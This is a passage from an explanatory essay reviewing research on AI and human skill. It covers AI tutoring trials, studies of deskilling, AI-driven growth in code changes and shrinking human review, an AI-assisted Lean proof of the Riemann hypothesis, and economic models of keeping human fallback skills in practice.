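These results are encouraging, but in each experiment someone had arranged for the students to talk to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low tested what happens when a school only makes one available. Over two school years, they randomly assigned whole year groups in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, in their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The website came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other mathematics software.

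The Khan Academy groups gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. The estimated gain was 0.14 standard deviations for a student who took part for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low note that these gains are about what they would expect, based on earlier research, from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

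Message records from the second year may explain why. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and consulted it in only 17 per cent of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

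The largest and longest of these trials found no sign that the programme harmed learning, but it is weak evidence about heavy use of AI. The students also couldn't get Khanmigo to do their work for them, and that kind of use seems to have caused the harm in Bastani's experiment. A student with a general chatbot at home can ask for answers instead of hints, which is quicker.

Requiring students to keep working may help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested a system in which students aimed to get three questions right in a row. The system alone didn't improve their scores on a later test. Adding AI help produced gains that were only marginally significant, mostly on material the students had practised.

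### How long the studies lasted

Most of the experiments that found harm were very short, and the longer studies mostly found none.

| Study | Time with AI | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | About 3 months | On other days in the same months |
| Pedersen and colleagues | At least 69 colonoscopies per doctor | About 4 to 6 months later, on average |
| Okumura and colleagues | 3 years | In other rooms during the same years |
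| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately |
| Liu and colleagues | Part of a session of about 15 minutes | Immediately |
| Kestin and colleagues | One lesson | Immediately |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Up to 2 school years | School tests each term |

None of these studies compared AI users with similar non-users long after the AI was removed, so none can show a lasting decline. Budzyń and colleagues found a decline but didn't follow the doctors to see whether it lasted. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI but found no significant decline. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates who had used AI for coursework, but those students had learned the material less well rather than lost a skill they already had.

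Longer experiments will be difficult because people in the comparison group can use AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers solved the problem with screen recordings, which are practical for an hour but not for a year. AI also changes so quickly that a five-year study could measure the effects of a tool that nobody uses any more.

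Colonoscopy may be the best place to test how learning with AI affects doctors' skills. Hospitals control when the AI is on, and they already record what each doctor finds. They could randomly assign new trainees to learn with or without AI for a year, then switch it off for everyone and compare the two groups' detection rates over the following year.

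## AI output: volume, checking and understanding

Tests without AI measure what people can do alone, but customers and readers mostly get work done with AI. That work could improve even as people's own skills fade. AI has clearly increased the amount of some kinds of work, especially code, and people are struggling to check it all.

### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

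The company measured output by counting *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the code that other developers normally review before they become part of the product. The average active developer's monthly total more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

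AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimated that using AI had raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from better AI models or from something unrelated to AI.

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem. The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly, which is good evidence that quality didn't collapse. But even if the share stays flat, the total number of faulty changes rises when developers make more changes. Developers also can't revert a fault that nobody has noticed, and they often repair a bad change instead of removing it. He and colleagues acknowledge that they can learn little from reverts about how hard the code will be to maintain.

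Reviewers couldn't keep up with the extra code. The total number of changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company used to make, it later made about 310. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on more changes than before (about 65, compared with 39), but they couldn't comment on most of them.

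Code review affects understanding as well as quality, because developers learn how a colleague's code works by reviewing it. Someone who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully or barely looked at it. If an AI reviewer catches the faults, the product may work well for years while fewer and fewer people understand it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found a fall in the rate of code review comments across 224 organisations. By June 2026, changes with visible AI use received comments at 36 per cent of the early 2024 rate for all changes, measured per thousand lines. The figure for other changes was 46 per cent, though some of those probably involved AI that left no trace. Cleaner code would also attract fewer comments, so the fall doesn't prove that reviewers were less careful.

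### From code to finished software

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

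| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues think that human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release, limits the gains. They estimate how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of this work, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate is low, at 0.25.

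Suppose that code and human work matter equally at one stage. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is ((c⁻³ + h⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3), where c is the amount of code, h is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by only 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26 per cent, unless people also did more or AI took over some of their work.

The gains look even smaller when measured by how much people use the new software. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four online marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found the good ones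 yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 and that average quality declined. As in desktop publishing, newcomers may have lowered the average.

### Scientific papers and untested ideas

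Submissions to ICLR, a large AI research conference, rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). The number of reviewers more than doubled in the first year of a rule that required authors to review other people's papers. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers get in, rose by only 31.9 per cent, so the average number of papers per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. These figures don't show how many of the extra papers AI helped to write, and research on AI was growing quickly anyway.

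There is even less evidence on whether AI has made papers better or worse. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) argues that universities and funders reward speed and volume, so AI tools appeal to researchers whatever they do to rigour or understanding. This is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show whether papers have got worse. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, note that the debate about low-quality AI research has so far had little data.

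A study led by researchers at Google surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Most of that time went back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026). Respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions and said they spent a lot of time checking what AI produced.

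A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and AI raises its number of ideas from 20 to 100, it will still test only ten, but it might choose better ones. The benefit depends on whether scientists can tell which ideas are promising before testing them. The survey can't show whether they can, because it records what scientists think about their own work.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that the scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of requests, for example by asking it to check or revise something. They did this more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The count excludes any checking they did outside the chat, such as running the code or repeating a calculation by hand.

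### A proof that nobody yet understands

Some mathematical results can be checked without relying on a busy reviewer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

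Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. He published no readable paper. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages, then called that a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

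- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two separate programs confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Two of the proof checkers also come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

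None of these checks requires anyone to follow the argument. A proof checker applies fixed rules to each line, much as a person could confirm that the moves in a chess game were all legal without knowing why the players made them. After the release, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this version also passed all its checks. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also used AI to help write a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November, the guide had reduced the central step to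 thirteen statements that it didn't yet prove. The computer checks had settled whether the theorem was true before people could write a complete explanation of it.

Some philosophers think this leaves out the main purpose of a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and learn from. I think they are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a theorem is true, but "empty" goes too far. The theorem is now known to be true, and other mathematicians can build on it while they work out why. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who had argued that his field should give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", such as explaining and refereeing proofs.

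The checks also don't mean that anyone could have produced the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so they required far less from the user.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The certification depended on an exact statement of what the proof had to show, and nobody can specify everything a customer-support program should do that exactly, let alone what makes a medical note or a history book good. A proof checker applies rules, whereas the AI reviewer at the company He and colleagues studied makes a judgement, which may be wrong.

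Readable work can also be hard to check. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written himself in the ordinary way. Torres notes that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours.

### Is AI like earlier tools?

People have often worried too much about what a new tool would do to the mind. Margondai and colleagues point out that Plato condemned writing for weakening memory, and few people now think literacy made humanity stupider. Classroom experiments found little harm from calculators. Other researchers have only partly replicated a well-known 2011 finding that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up.

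Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults. Those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because people whose memory is failing may stop using computers. In a less reassuring study they cite, people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, and it declined faster over three years.

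Fears that a tool will make people stupid have usually been wrong, but fears that people will lose the particular skill it replaces have been right much more often. Pilots who always navigate with the computer, for example, get worse at navigating without it. This history is therefore only modestly comforting if AI replaces many skills at once.

The main argument that AI differs from earlier tools is that it can do some of the thinking they left to people. Aniket Kittur, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* (Communications of the ACM) that people have never before had tools that "approximate the high level thinking of humans". Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about writing and analysis. Earlier tools stored information or did calculations but left people to compose the argument, which AI can also do. They call this a hypothesis with little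 evidence so far.

Earlier machines did take over some judgement. Compositors once decided where a line should end, and TeX now does it. But Knuth and Plass first had to work out a rule, which anyone can read. AI can make thousands of kinds of judgement without anyone writing down the rules, so a person who wants to know why it made one often has no rule to consult.

AI's mistakes are also harder to predict. Guest (2025) points out in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that a calculator's input is exact and its answer easy to verify, whereas a request to a chatbot is much less precise and it can be unclear whether the answer is what the user wanted. A model's stated confidence is little help. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models, when asked how sure they were, mostly answered 80 to 100 per cent whether or not they were right. Newer models may judge their own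 accuracy better, but users still can't assume that a model will make mistakes in the same places a person would.

Guest adds that a tool can be harmless for an adult who already has the skill but harm a child who hasn't learned it yet. On this view, whether AI is "like a calculator" depends partly on what the user could do before using it.

AI can also do much of the checking. Spell-checkers and auditing software caught only narrow kinds of error, and a person still had to judge the work as a whole. AI can write a program, review it and explain it to the person who asked for it. If it does all three well, people may need less skill to get good work, and the explanation may help them learn.

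A reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes, and two reviewers each catch 80 per cent of them. If the reviewers miss mistakes independently, only about four will get past both. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same ones, 20 will get through, and the second review will only make people more confident in the work. A human reviewer is useful partly because people tend to make different mistakes from AI, even if they make more of them.

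### When it pays to keep people in practice

If AI usually does the work better, practising without it costs money. Economists have begun to model when a firm would pay that cost.

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) consider a worker who is less productive than AI but must take over when it fails. If the AI gets 90 of every 100 tasks right and the worker gets 50, giving the worker 10 of the tasks for practice loses the firm about four correct results (10 × 0.4) while the AI is working. Suppose this practice later raises the worker's score from 50 to 70 when the AI is down. If the AI fails 5 per cent of the time, the firm gains an average of one correct result per 100 tasks in the next period, which is less than the four it lost. If the AI fails 30 per cent of the time, the firm gains six.

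A firm that wants only a fallback should give the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they improve fastest and start furthest behind. But workers can leave, and Singh and colleagues assume that competing firms pay about the same, so a firm attracts people partly by offering work that builds skill. The firm may then give the most practice instead to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI.

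They also separate how good the AI is when it works from how often it works. A more reliable AI has less need for a human fallback, but one that fails constantly is barely worth using. The firm may therefore involve people most when reliability is in between.

Gan and Gan study the people who check work rather than those who produce it. In their model, human skill helps even while the automatic checker is working. Suppose a reviewer catches half the errors that the checker misses. If the checker misses 20, the reviewer catches 10, but if a better checker misses only two, the reviewer catches one. Keeping the reviewer in practice costs as much as before but now catches a tenth as many errors, so a sensible organisation may cut the practice.

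The table shows the result in their numerical illustration.

| Errors detected | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---:|---:|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice. If these detection rates stayed fixed and errors were always equally common, it would miss fewer errors overall as long as its checker was down less than about 19 per cent of the time. In the model, it also starts retraining as soon as the checker fails, and the gap between the two organisations during a failure shrinks to 6 points within ten periods. The better checker can therefore be the right choice even though it leaves people much less prepared. The calculation changes if errors during a failure do far more damage, or if someone hostile waits for a failure to exploit.

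Retraining after a failure takes time, so an organisation that needs a minimum level of skill has to start above it. Gan and Gan give an example in which new training takes four periods to take effect and people lose 10 per cent of their skill in each period. An organisation that always needs 100 units of skill must begin with about 137 (100 ÷ 0.9³), because its skill shrinks three times before the training helps.

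Both models rest on assumptions that real firms may not meet. Both assume that managers foresee how skill will fade, but Air France, Airbus and the regulators didn't foresee this for the procedure that crews were supposed to use when airspeed readings failed. Gan and Gan also assume that the organisation knows when the checker has stopped working. If the checker began missing errors and nobody noticed, the outcome would be worse because nobody would begin retraining. Some tools make expert judgement more valuable, which would weaken Gan and Gan's main result. Their percentages are illustrative, not estimates from a real organisation.

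Another assumption in the models is that the fallback is a person. A firm could instead pay for a second AI from another supplier. That would work well during an ordinary outage, but less well if both systems made the same mistake.

People may stop checking even when they have kept the skill. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes too expensive as AI gets more reliable, so a firm may prefer a less reliable system. If the reward for catching an error is fixed, checking pays less as errors become rarer. A reviewer who earns £100 for each error caught can expect up to £1 per item if one item in 100 is wrong, but no more than a penny if one in 10,000 is.

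A firm also has less reason to pay for practice if other people bear most of the harm from its mistakes. Regulators in some dangerous industries therefore require practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed nuclear reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

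Practice hours are only a rough guide to whether someone could take over. Gan and Gan recommend testing directly how many errors people detect without the checker. A software company could do this by planting known faults in a sample of code changes, switching off the AI reviewer for those changes, and counting how many faults its developers find.
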